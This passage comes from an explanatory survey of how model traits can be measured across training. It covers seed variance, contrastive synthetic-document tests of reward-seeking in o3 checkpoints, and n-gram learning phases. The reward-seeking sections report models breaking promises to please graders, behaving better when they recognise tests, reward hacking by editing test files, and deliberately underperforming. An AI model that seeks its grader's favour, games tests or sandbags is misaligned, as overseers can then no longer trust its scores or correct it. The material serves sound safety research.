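Researchers can test a method for finding traits by fine-tuning a model to have a known trait, as in the experiments with owls, and checking whether the method finds it. A method that misses a trait its testers put there is unlikely to find one they don't know about. Finding the trait is weaker evidence that the method works, because a trait trained in over a short run may be cruder and easier to find than one that emerged from a long training pipeline. Likewise, a model organism shows that a certain kind of training can produce a trait, but not that ordinary models acquire it that way.

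### Repeating a run

All of these comparisons can go wrong if the two models would have differed anyway. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish claims about a model from claims about the procedure that made it. They trained BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. They also released 28 checkpoints for each of five runs.

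They then used the models to build systems that worked out which person a pronoun referred to. Accuracy varied little with the seed, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but gender bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, measured as the correlation between a system's choices for 60 occupations and the real proportions of men and women in those jobs. A researcher with only one of these models could have reported almost no bias or a strong one.

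Sellam and colleagues next tried to reduce the correlation by continuing to train each model on text with some pronouns swapped. The average fell from 0.42 to 0.26. The ranges before and after overlapped, but most models improved compared with their own earlier versions. They also trained 25 new models on swapped text from the beginning. These averaged 0.19, but the difference from 0.26 could easily have been chance (p = 0.13). If they had ignored that the test covered only 60 occupations, they would have calculated p = 0.005 and probably reported the difference as real.

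Later work on Pythia is more reassuring about training in general. Van der Wal and colleagues found clearly unusual accuracy in only two of 50 runs, and in both the loss had suddenly jumped during training. Agreement between seeds on individual answers peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to the moderate level of the finished models. Their measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds, which they attribute more to poor tests than to real differences in bias. Poor tests may also explain part of the spread in BERT.

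It is hard to check whether larger models behave the same way. Another team trained ten models with 7 billion weights each, using different seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues noted in 2025 that the checkpoints were not public.

### Runs that learn different rules

Sometimes different seeds lead to different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, set up a problem like that of the coin at the end of the level. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid ones. Two rules fitted every training example:

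- Counting: a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- Nesting: a string is valid if, in addition, no bracket closes before its partner has opened.

The string "(())" passes both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and "(()))" fails both. Every network learned to classify strings of these kinds with at least 99% accuracy. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as "))((", which pass only the counting rule.

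The networks fell into clusters: one followed the counting rule, another mostly followed the nesting rule, and a small third group classified a string as valid whenever its first bracket was an opening one. That shortcut misclassifies half of the invalid training strings, so these networks can't have been relying on it for strings like those in training. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on such strings.

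Part of the variation came from the design of the networks. Networks with a single layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on their settings and seed. The researchers ran each combination of settings 15 times, pairing each of five sets of starting weights with each of three data orders.

The researchers could often tell which rule a network would follow without testing it on an unfamiliar string. A transformer contains attention heads, components that control how much the network draws on each earlier position in the text. In some networks, one head distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all the others. These networks usually followed the nesting rule.

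Li and colleagues tested whether the head carries out the rule by forcing all the heads to spread their attention evenly. Networks whose heads consistently picked out the misplaced brackets got worse at the nesting rule, as expected. But networks with the more common kind of head, whose pattern changed according to how the string ended, got better. That pattern was a good sign that a network followed the rule, even though it made the network follow the rule less well. On familiar strings, the intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average.

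A second experiment gave similar results in 79 models that learned to turn English statements into questions. An attention pattern predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to new sentences, but removing the pattern left the behaviour essentially unchanged.

These models are tiny, and the researchers chose their rules in advance. Li and colleagues expect single heads and random variation to matter less in larger models. Still, a researcher who had trained just one of the 270 networks could have studied it thoroughly and described a rule that a network trained from the next seed would not follow. Biderman and colleagues, in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, describe the same problem in sparse autoencoders, which can learn different features when their own starting weights change. A finding from one run may apply only to that run, and studying that run alone, however carefully, cannot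 rule this out.

### How many seeds are enough?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new data mixture raises the rate of flattery from 20% to 30%. If every run with the same mixture produced exactly the same flattery rate, the developer could train one model on each mixture and sample about 290 outputs from each model. This would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there were none.

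But runs vary. Let s be the standard deviation of the true trait rate between runs, m the number of outputs tested per run, p(1 − p) the variance of a single output, and d the difference to detect. The number of runs needed for each mixture is then roughly

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s² + p(1 − p)/m] / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Say that s is 10 percentage points and the developer tests 500 outputs per run. For rates of 20% and 30%, p(1 − p) averages 0.185, so the bracket is 0.01 + 0.00037 and n is about 16.3. The developer also has to estimate s from the runs, which adds about one more. Rounded up, that makes 18 runs for each mixture, or 36 in all. If s were 5 points, 6 runs for each mixture would be enough.

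Testing 10,000 outputs per run instead of 500 reduces the number of runs needed only from 18 to 17, because almost all the uncertainty comes from differences between runs. With a single run of each mixture, the more flattering mixture would appear less flattering about a quarter of the time.

Pairing helps much more. If the developer trains on both mixtures from the same set of checkpoints, the two runs in each pair will tend to score high or low together. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8, 6 pairs would be enough.

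The formula assumes that trait rates are spread fairly evenly around an average. The bracket networks suggest a worse possibility, in which every run either always flatters or never does. An average of 20% would then mean that one run in five always flattered. The developer would learn no more from each run than from a single output in the first case, and would need about 290 runs of each mixture.

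### Who can study the strongest models

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think took 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, which would cost about $2.75 million to rent. At that price, the 36 runs in the example would cost about $99 million. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days, so repeating only that part would cost far less, but it would not measure variation that began in pretraining.

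Limited access is an obstacle, as well as money. Xu and colleagues point out that the most capable models are available only through their companies' interfaces. These companies rarely share checkpoints and usually keep their training data and reinforcement learning runs private. Even the strongest models with public weights typically come without their training data.

Many studies of reinforcement learning start from a model with public weights but secret pretraining data, which can undermine an experiment that seems well controlled. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if the pretraining data included the test questions, rewards unrelated to the right answer can raise the score as much as correct rewards. They therefore released versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, after removing practice problems that overlapped with the pretraining data.

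Most outsiders therefore work on smaller or weaker models and hope that the results carry over. The gap in size has narrowed. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, both far more than for any Pythia model. But fully open models are still less capable than the best models with public weights, so a trait that depends on capability, such as recognising a test, may appear in them late or not at all.

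The alternative is to work with a developer, as anyone studying checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 must. This gives outside researchers access to the models people worry about most, but the developer decides which checkpoints to share and whether others may check the results. The researchers would also still need the developer to pay for repeated runs, because they could not separate the effect of the training recipe from chance variation due to the random seed with only one run.

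## Measuring a behavioural trait so that it can be followed through training

A developer who compares the flattery rates of two checkpoints assumes that the score means the same thing for both, which can easily be wrong. If the later model has become better at recognising tests, its flattery rate may fall while its behaviour towards real users stays the same. The rate can also hold steady while the reason for the behaviour changes, so a problem can grow throughout a run without changing the score.

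### What a usable measure needs

The measured rate of a trait applies only to the kind of input it was measured on. A model may try to please the user in ordinary chat but try to please its grader in coding tasks that resemble its training. For this reason, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* treats reward-seeking (the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards) as a property of a model on a stated kind of input. The inputs also have to give the trait a chance to appear, so a test of promise-breaking needs inputs on which the model regularly makes promises.

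The scoring rule should leave little to judgement. A short program can check whether some code contains more single than double quotation marks. Deciding whether an answer shows that the model suspects a test usually takes a second model as judge, and that judge has to stay the same at every checkpoint, because a change of judge can look the same on a graph as a change in behaviour. A reader of *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, an online study, found a note in its files that scores from different judges were not strictly comparable, and suggested that a change of judge might explain part of a large jump early in fine-tuning. The reply was that the note was out of date and that one judge had scored every stage.

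Researchers also need a rule for outputs they can't score. In the reward-seeking experiments, they dropped garbled outputs and refusals. That is sensible, but if one checkpoint refuses more often than another, its remaining outputs may come from a different mix of tasks.

A reliable measure gives about the same result when someone repeats it. If 24% of 300 outputs show the trait, the 95% interval from sampling outputs alone is roughly 19% to 29%. If the measurement includes a training step, a repeat has to include that step too, and the results may then vary more than they would from sampling alone. Measuring the same trait in several ways is another useful check.

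Checkpoints are hardest to compare when one comes from pretraining and the other from post-training. The OLMo 3 study found that models wrote about being in a test in only about 1% of outputs during pretraining. This low figure may partly reflect the form of the answers, because a model that has not yet learned to write out its reasoning has few chances to mention that it suspects a test.

A measure can meet all these conditions and still capture the wrong thing. For example, anyone can repeat a count of compliments exactly, but the count would miss a model that flatters users by agreeing with their mistakes.

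### One output, several motives

Suppose a model promises a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its coding task. It keeps the promise and admits that it failed the task. The model may have learned to be honest, or only that graders reward honesty. Either would produce the same output and the same trait rate. The coin agent's behaviour was ambiguous in the same way until someone moved the coin.

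More training of the same kind would not separate the two motives, because both earn the same reward. They lead to different behaviour only when the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants, or when no grader is present.

Sometimes a model's motive is plain from its reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a short account of joint research by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a late checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

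Counting such cases is a poor way to follow a trend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that, on tests designed to provoke this behaviour, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained the action without the reasoning. Neither rate differed by more than three points between the checkpoints, which would suggest that little had changed during training. A method that altered what the model believed about its grader gave a very different result.

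### Models that recognise tests

A related weakness of safety tests is that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to do. The company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open-weight models more often mention that they are being tested, and that this inflates their safety scores.

The effect is a particular problem when following a model through training, because the model's tendency to recognise tests changes from stage to stage. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* used five safety benchmarks to measure how often models wrote that they might be in a test. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate substantially, preference training sharply lowered it, and reinforcement learning raised it again. Olmo 3.1 Think, which is the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think with about three more weeks of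 reinforcement learning, mentioned tests roughly twice as often.

A model's measured rate of rule-breaking can fall during training because the model gets better at recognising tests. Suppose a model breaks a rule 30% of the time when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 10% of tests early in training and 50% late in training, the measured rate falls from 0.9 × 30% = 27% to 0.5 × 30% = 15%, but the model would break the rule outside tests as often as before.

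Researchers could correct for the model recognising a test if they knew how often it did so, but they mostly see only what the model writes. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

It is also hard to say exactly what the model has recognised. In an example OpenAI published, a model deciding whether to falsify logs speculated that its score might depend on certain keywords. It called its situation both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". A researcher who counts only mentions of a test would miss some of this reasoning, though it could affect the model's behaviour in much the same way.

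### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues deal with both problems by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes. The simplest way would be to put the new information in the prompt, but models may distrust it. In one example that the team selected, the newer model GPT-5.5 saw that a grader and a user wanted different styles of code, interpreted the difference as a test and chose the user's style. It may have wanted to help the user or thought that the real grader would reward that choice.

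The team instead used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many invented documents that treat some claim as true. The documents resemble pretraining text, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, and the training uses the usual next-token loss. Afterwards the model tends to use the claim as if it had learned it in pretraining, which is all "belief" means here.

The contrastive version goes as follows:

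1. Choose a feature with two incompatible versions, such as single or double quotation marks in Python code, and two authorities, such as the grader and OpenAI's leadership.
2. Describe two imaginary worlds. In one, the grader rewards single quotation marks and the leadership wants double ones. In the other, their preferences are reversed.
3. Use a language model to turn these descriptions into documents. The team produced about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, for each authority's preference, so each copy of the model trained on about 20 million tokens.
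4. Fine-tune one copy of the checkpoint on the documents from each world.
5. Give both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning any preference, and compare how often they use single quotation marks.

The documents describe what the authorities want but never how AI models respond, because a copy trained on examples of models obeying a grader might simply imitate them. Anthropic, by contrast, has studied the influence of descriptions of AI behaviour by fine-tuning models on documents about a fictional Claude that is driven to maximise reward. Anthropic's two sets of documents also differed in size, at 92.3 million and 149.9 million tokens. That difference would be a serious flaw in a contrastive test, so the Apollo and OpenAI team matched the number of documents and tokens for each authority.

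The documents need to put two authorities in direct conflict, so that the model cannot satisfy one by assuming that it agrees with the other. The team's early experiments used documents about only one authority. Researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the test could not identify the one it was trained to please.

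### Why the gap is in log-odds

Let R₁ be the rate of the feature in the copy that believes the grader wants it, and R₂ the rate in the copy that believes the grader wants the opposite. The team's measure is

Δ = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)]

A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Δ compares log-odds instead of subtracting R₂ from R₁ directly because differences between rates are compressed near 0 and 100%. A log-odds gap of 1 is about 24 percentage points when the rates are near 50%, but less than 5 points when they are near 95%. Since a feature can become much more or less common during training, a simple difference could shrink even if the grader's influence did not.

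When almost none or almost all outputs show the feature, a single output can change the log-odds a great deal. If none of 300 outputs show it, the log-odds are infinite. The team avoids this by adding one imaginary output with the feature and one without it. Even with this correction, going from 0 to 1 output in 300 changes the log-odds by 0.7.

The subtraction also removes some unwanted effects of the documents. Suppose that influences on the model add up on the log-odds scale. Let b be the tendency to show the feature before fine-tuning, s any shift that both sets of documents produce, g the influence of the grader's preference and d the influence of the other authority's. The two copies then have log-odds of

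b + s + g − d and b + s − g + d

and the gap between them is 2(g − d). The original tendency and the shared shift cancel out. What is left is a comparison between two authorities, so a gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both or that it gives them equal weight.

### Promises and lies in the o3 checkpoints

OpenAI provided four checkpoints of o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. One experiment compared an early checkpoint with a late one on the task with the file-editing tool. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use the tool, and could complete the task only by breaking that promise. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse.

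| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards task completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the log-odds gap is ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91), or 1.901 + 2.314. For the early one, it is ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.24/0.76), or −0.405 + 1.153. The change of belief therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by nearly 70 at the late checkpoint and roughly doubled them at the early one.

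The late checkpoint with the honest-grader documents looks very well behaved, with a rate of 9%, but the comparison suggests that much of this honesty depended on what the model expected its grader to reward. Measuring that copy alone would not have shown this. A second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, produced the same pattern of a small gap early and a large one late.

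Both early copies broke promises much less often than the early checkpoint had before it read any documents. The team suspects that reading so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in both copies, regardless of what the documents said the grader wanted. If this lowered both rates equally, the gap between them is unaffected, but neither 40% nor 24% describes the original checkpoint. The late copy's rate of 87% was close to the late checkpoint's original rate, so teaching it that the grader wanted the task finished hardly changed its behaviour.

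Another limitation is that these figures come from a version of o3 without safety training, so they do not describe the model that OpenAI released. Safety training might have reduced the gap but would not necessarily have removed it, because OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had safety training and still leaned towards the grader when the team tested it.

### Fourteen coding tests

Honesty is an awkward subject for measurement because models may already have strong tendencies about it. The team therefore also used three low-stakes features of Python code: whether a list is built with a comprehension or a for-loop, which quotation marks are used, and whether a program handles an error or stops. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Testing each pair of authorities on each feature in both directions required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint,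 or 144 in all.

The researchers then ran these models through 14 coding evaluations. Four were general coding tests, including the task with the promise. The other ten placed the model in situations such as deciding whether to disable an oversight monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of its code. On average, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did, whether the grader was in conflict with users, leadership or EU law. The researchers estimated the probability of an increase at 1.000 for each of these pairs. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on the promise task, but smaller and less certain on two of the general tests.

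When neither authority was the grader, the gaps stayed near zero or changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* uses this to argue that the later checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to any authority in the documents. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that gives users and leadership equal weight will show no gap between them however well it absorbs the documents. If such a model absorbed the documents twice as well late in training, its grader gap would double while the gap between users and leadership stayed at zero. The team separately examined better absorption, longer reasoning and other possible causes, and concluded that none adequately explained the rise.

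The 95% intervals are narrow because they are calculated from many outputs, but they do not account for chance differences between fine-tuning runs. The checkpoints also all came from one reinforcement learning run, so it is unknown whether another seed would have produced the same trend.

### Testing the method on known cases

To check the method, the researchers trained three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each, they told the model whom to please, kept the attempts in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning to remove any trace of the instruction, and fine-tuned it on the results.

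On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three. The model organism trained to please the grader, for example, had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when the opponent was the user. On the other three general coding tests, the organism trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team points out that gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader to begin with, and that this organism had learned its role less well than the others. Those explanations are reasonable, but the team offered them after seeing the result. Changes in the gap are safer to rely on than its absolute size, and training had moved this model towards users on all four tests, as intended.

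Two further models came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It had trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and they learned to cheat by editing the test files. Exploiting a grader's flaws in this way is called reward hacking. It differs from reward-seeking because a model might learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without taking account of what its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model may also behave well, if it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour.

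As one would expect, models that cheated extensively were more sensitive to their grader. When the models chose between comprehensions and for-loops on short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more strongly than Kimi did.

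This is good evidence that the method can detect a large increase in reward-seeking, but it does little to calibrate the scale. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of research ideas from the same team, acknowledges that each of these models was used to answer only one yes-or-no question. A better test would use a series of models with known, increasing amounts of reward-seeking and check whether the gap grows as reward-seeking increases.

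The method also can't determine why a model tries to please its grader. The model might want approval for its own sake, or to avoid changes to some other goal. One suggestion in the list is to vary a different belief: whether the grader has any power over the model's long-term goals. A model that wants approval only to protect another goal should stop seeking it once it believes the grader has no such power.

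### The attempt on Olmo 3

Outsiders cannot repeat the o3 experiment because OpenAI has not released the checkpoints, but they can apply the method to other models using the documents the team published for this purpose. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026), who was taking a course in AI safety research, tried it on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards and did not find the effect. The post, dated 4 December, includes the code, the documents, the fine-tuned weights and every output.

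One explanation is that Olmo 3 differs from o3. The results for Kimi K2.5 make this plausible, since that model had almost no gap before Redwood's training and only a modest one afterwards. A model also needs some knowledge that it has a grader in order to favour it, and a weaker model may have less. But Olmo models can learn to cheat. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a 7-billion-weight Olmo model that learned reward hacking during reinforcement learning and became one of the most misaligned models in the experiment. Its training included synthetic documents, so the result doesn't show that Olmo 3's ordinary training would have the same effect.

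The amount and kind of training may matter more. The gap in o3 grew during a large commercial run, and a shorter run might have ended before the gap became visible. Olmo 3 also went through supervised fine-tuning with safety examples, and then preference training, before its reinforcement learning began. Comparing the released Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 Think models would partly test this explanation. Olmo 3.1 Think had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data and mentioned tests about twice as often, so a grader gap might appear there even if it is absent in Olmo 3.

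The method itself could also have failed. Its inventors had to adjust their recipe and documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model might mean only that the setup was poor. A model trained too little on the documents could state the grader's preference when asked but did not think of it while coding, and one trained too much began to print fake documents in the middle of a test. Sometimes a model learned the wrong thing, as when the team tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored too highly on a benchmark. In some transcripts the model believed that this had already happened, and deliberately did badly because it thought it was no longer clever enough to do well.

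The first explanation to check is that the method doesn't work on Olmo, because the other two matter only if it does. Someone could train an Olmo 3 model to please its grader, apply the same documents and see whether a gap appears. If no gap appears, we can learn almost nothing about reinforcement learning from the earlier null result. If one does, the earlier result is evidence that reinforcement learning with automatic checks does not always produce measurable reward-seeking, and the rise in o3 must depend on something more specific about that model or its training.

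The same check will be necessary for stronger models. In the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers expected that more capable models might notice when invented facts don't fit with everything else they know, and thought that developers could already train current models to spot such facts. A model that recognised the documents as a test might hide its preference for the grader, and its gap would then fall towards zero even though the preference remained.

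## The order in which language models learn during pretraining

Word prediction is much easier to track during training than reward-seeking, because every checkpoint assigns a probability to every possible next word. Researchers have compared these probabilities across many models and found that the models go through similar stages in nearly the same order. Early in pretraining, a model's predictions depend mostly on how common each word is. Later they depend on the previous word, and then on progressively more of the preceding text.

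### From single words to longer sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words: a unigram is one word, a bigram two and a trigram three. An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting how often each word followed the previous n − 1 words in its training text. For a trigram model,

P(wine | of red) = count("of red wine") / count("of red")

Given the unfinished sentence "She drank a glass of red", a unigram model uses none of the preceding words and gives the highest probability to "the", the most common word in English. A bigram model uses only "red", so it might favour "and", "light" or "carpet". A trigram model uses "of red", which makes "wine", "meat" and "tape" more likely. A 5-gram model uses "a glass of red" and would put nearly all its probability on "wine".

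Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 checkpoints to find out whether neural language models go through these stages in order. Many of the checkpoints came from the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion weights, and others from existing copies of the older model GPT-2. The researchers also trained 18 small models, six each of the transformer, Mamba and RWKV architectures. Mamba and RWKV carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each earlier word. Models with the same seed saw the same text at the same step.

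The researchers tested every checkpoint on words in ordinary web sentences that were not in the training data. They compared the log-probability each checkpoint gave a word with those from n-gram models of the same training text. In all the models, agreement with the unigram model peaked first, then with the bigram model, and so on up to 5-grams. Agreement with the shorter n-gram models fell as agreement with the longer ones rose, and it fell further in larger models. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 new models correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, even between architectures.

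N-gram models overlap, since a common word also tends to be common after any particular phrase. Michaelov and colleagues therefore fitted an equation that separates their contributions:

log P(word) ≈ a + b₁ log P_unigram + b₂ log P_5-gram + b₃ similarity

The last term measures how close the word is in meaning to the words before it. It would favour "wine" in the example because "wine" is related to "drank" and "glass", but it would also favour "bottle". The fitted values of b₁, b₂ and b₃ changed in three phases:

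- The weight on word frequency, b₁, rose steeply and the weight on similarity rose with it, while 5-grams contributed nothing.
- The weight on word frequency fell and the weight on 5-grams rose.
- All the weights changed more slowly and began to level off.

At the end of the first phase, when a model has learned little beyond which words are common, the equation explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities, depending on the model. The share then fell, but apart from the first steps of training it never dropped below half. It fell furthest in the largest Pythia models. These were doing better on standard benchmarks by then, so they had probably learned to use information that the three measures leave out.

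A good fit to a 5-gram model does not prove that a network counts n-grams internally, since any model that predicts the same text well will partly agree with it. Still, even late in training, the models kept some of their early bias toward common words, giving them more probability than the 5-gram counts would justify.

The timing was less regular than the order. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes generally entered later. The evidence on architecture is limited because the Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 170 million weights and trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

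A much smaller experiment suggests why models might pause at each stage. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) trained a simplified transformer on an artificial language of five words, in which each word depended on the two before it. Both of the transformer's attention heads first learned to attend to the previous word, which made the transformer a bigram model. The loss then barely changed for a long time, until one head shifted to the word two places back and the loss dropped quickly. The gradient is close to zero at the bigram solution, so gradient descent hardly moves the weights even though a better solution exists.

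Even small models learn more than n-grams. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages that earlier researchers had identified in one small model. The model learned bigrams first, then longer patterns that can have gaps in them. It then formed one kind of attention head, followed by a second kind called induction heads. The researchers could distinguish a fifth stage in their measurements but could not determine what mainly changed during it.

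### Simple statistics first

The n-gram stages seem to be a case of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) gives a precise version of this idea for networks that classify inputs. It proposes that a network first uses the class means, such as the average color of ship pictures, which are bluer than deer pictures. The network then uses covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and only later higher-order structure, which involves three or more pixels at once and includes sharp edges.

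They worked this out exactly for a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. Let m be the difference between the class means and C the covariance within the classes. The neuron's weights first turn towards

w ∝ m

and then towards

w ∝ C⁻¹m

which corrects for the way the inputs vary together. Higher-order structure adds a further correction after that.

For larger networks, Refinetti and colleagues had to rely on experiments. They trained an image classifier on real photographs and trained copies of it, with the same starting weights, on synthetic images. One synthetic set matched the mean and covariance of each class of photograph but had no other structure, so the images were shapeless blurs. When tested on real photographs, the copy trained on these blurs matched the original's accuracy for about the first 50 training steps. Copies trained on two more realistic synthetic sets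 matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real images, then tested them on images of one class edited to have the mean and covariance of another. Early checkpoints often assigned the edited images to the second class. One type of network did this in over 40% of cases after about 1,000 steps, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Later checkpoints did this much less often.

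Belrose and colleagues also proved that n-gram frequencies are the same kind of statistic. Let x be 1 if a given position in a text holds the word "red" and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the next position holds "wine". The average of x is the frequency of "red", and the average of x × y is the frequency of "red wine". Unigram frequencies are therefore means, covariances can be calculated from bigram frequencies, and the frequencies of longer n-grams correspond to higher-order statistics.

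To test this on Pythia, Belrose and colleagues generated nonsense text with the unigram or bigram frequencies of real text and no other structure. The loss on this text fell until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000 as the models began to rely on other structure in real language. In the larger models it later fell again. The researchers think these models had learned to infer a passage's unusual statistics from its earlier words, though their only evidence is that this ability appeared at about the same time as the second fall in loss.

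This work partly solves the problem raised by the coin agent of how to measure, before training, which rule a network will learn most easily. But *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) found that the difficulty of a pattern also depends on the rest of the data. The paper describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). In the images studied, the amplitudes determine how pairs of pixels vary together, and the phases carry edges and other higher-order structure. A network learning to tell cotton from lace used the amplitudes first and the phases later.

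Ricci and colleagues then calculated how many examples a single neuron needs in order to learn from the phases alone. If the N pixels of an image are uncorrelated, the number grows roughly as N³, which is about 17 million for a 16 by 16 patch. If the amplitudes fall off with frequency as they do in natural images, the number grows only slightly faster than N, even though the amplitudes don't help to tell the classes apart.

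### Spectral bias

Spectral bias, which is easily confused with simplicity bias, is the tendency of neural networks to learn the parts of a function that vary slowly with the input before the parts that vary rapidly. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network to reproduce the sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones were up to ten times as large.

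*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) calculated that, for a simple type of network, the time needed to learn a wave grows as the square of its frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency takes 100 times as long. In *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021), Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs measured this bias toward learning low frequencies first in modern image classifiers.

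The two accounts lead to different predictions. Spectral bias implies that a network trained on labels with rapidly varying errors will learn the true labels first and the errors later. Rahaman and colleagues saw this with handwritten digits, where the network was closest to the true labels after about 200 steps and then got worse as it fitted the errors. Simplicity bias implies that an early checkpoint will classify a meaningless blur as a ship if the blur has the mean and covariance of ship images.

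Simplicity bias can occur without the learned function growing more complex. When Refinetti and colleagues trained a single neuron, the boundary between the classes stayed a straight line throughout, and only its angle changed as the neuron began to use more complex statistics of the data.

There may still be a common cause. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks might favour patterns that are unusually common in their data, and that nature, or the way people collect data, makes simple statistics and slow variation common. Rahaman and colleagues' result does not fit this idea well, because their network learned the slow waves first even when they were the smallest part of the curve. Biderman and colleagues also point to OpenFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its predictions were nearly flat early in training, then gained further spatial dimensions one after another.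 This looks like a bias towards simplicity, but it is unclear whether either account could have predicted it.

### How a smooth loss can hide sudden gains

If models learn in stages, one might expect the pretraining loss to fall in steps. It usually falls smoothly, because it is an average over a great many skills that improve at different times. Suppose that a model needs ten skills, each equally important, and that the loss on skill i after t thousand steps is

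L_i(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(4(t − c_i)))

This curve stays near 1, drops sharply around time c_i and then stays near 0. Let the drops come at 500, 1,500, 2,500 and so on up to 9,500 steps.

| Steps | Skill 4 | Skill 5 | Skill 6 | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3,000 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 4,000 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
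| 6,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 7,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The loss on each skill falls by 0.76 within a thousand steps, but the average loss falls steadily by 0.10. Anyone who tracked only the average would miss all ten phase transitions (short stretches of training in which something changes abruptly).

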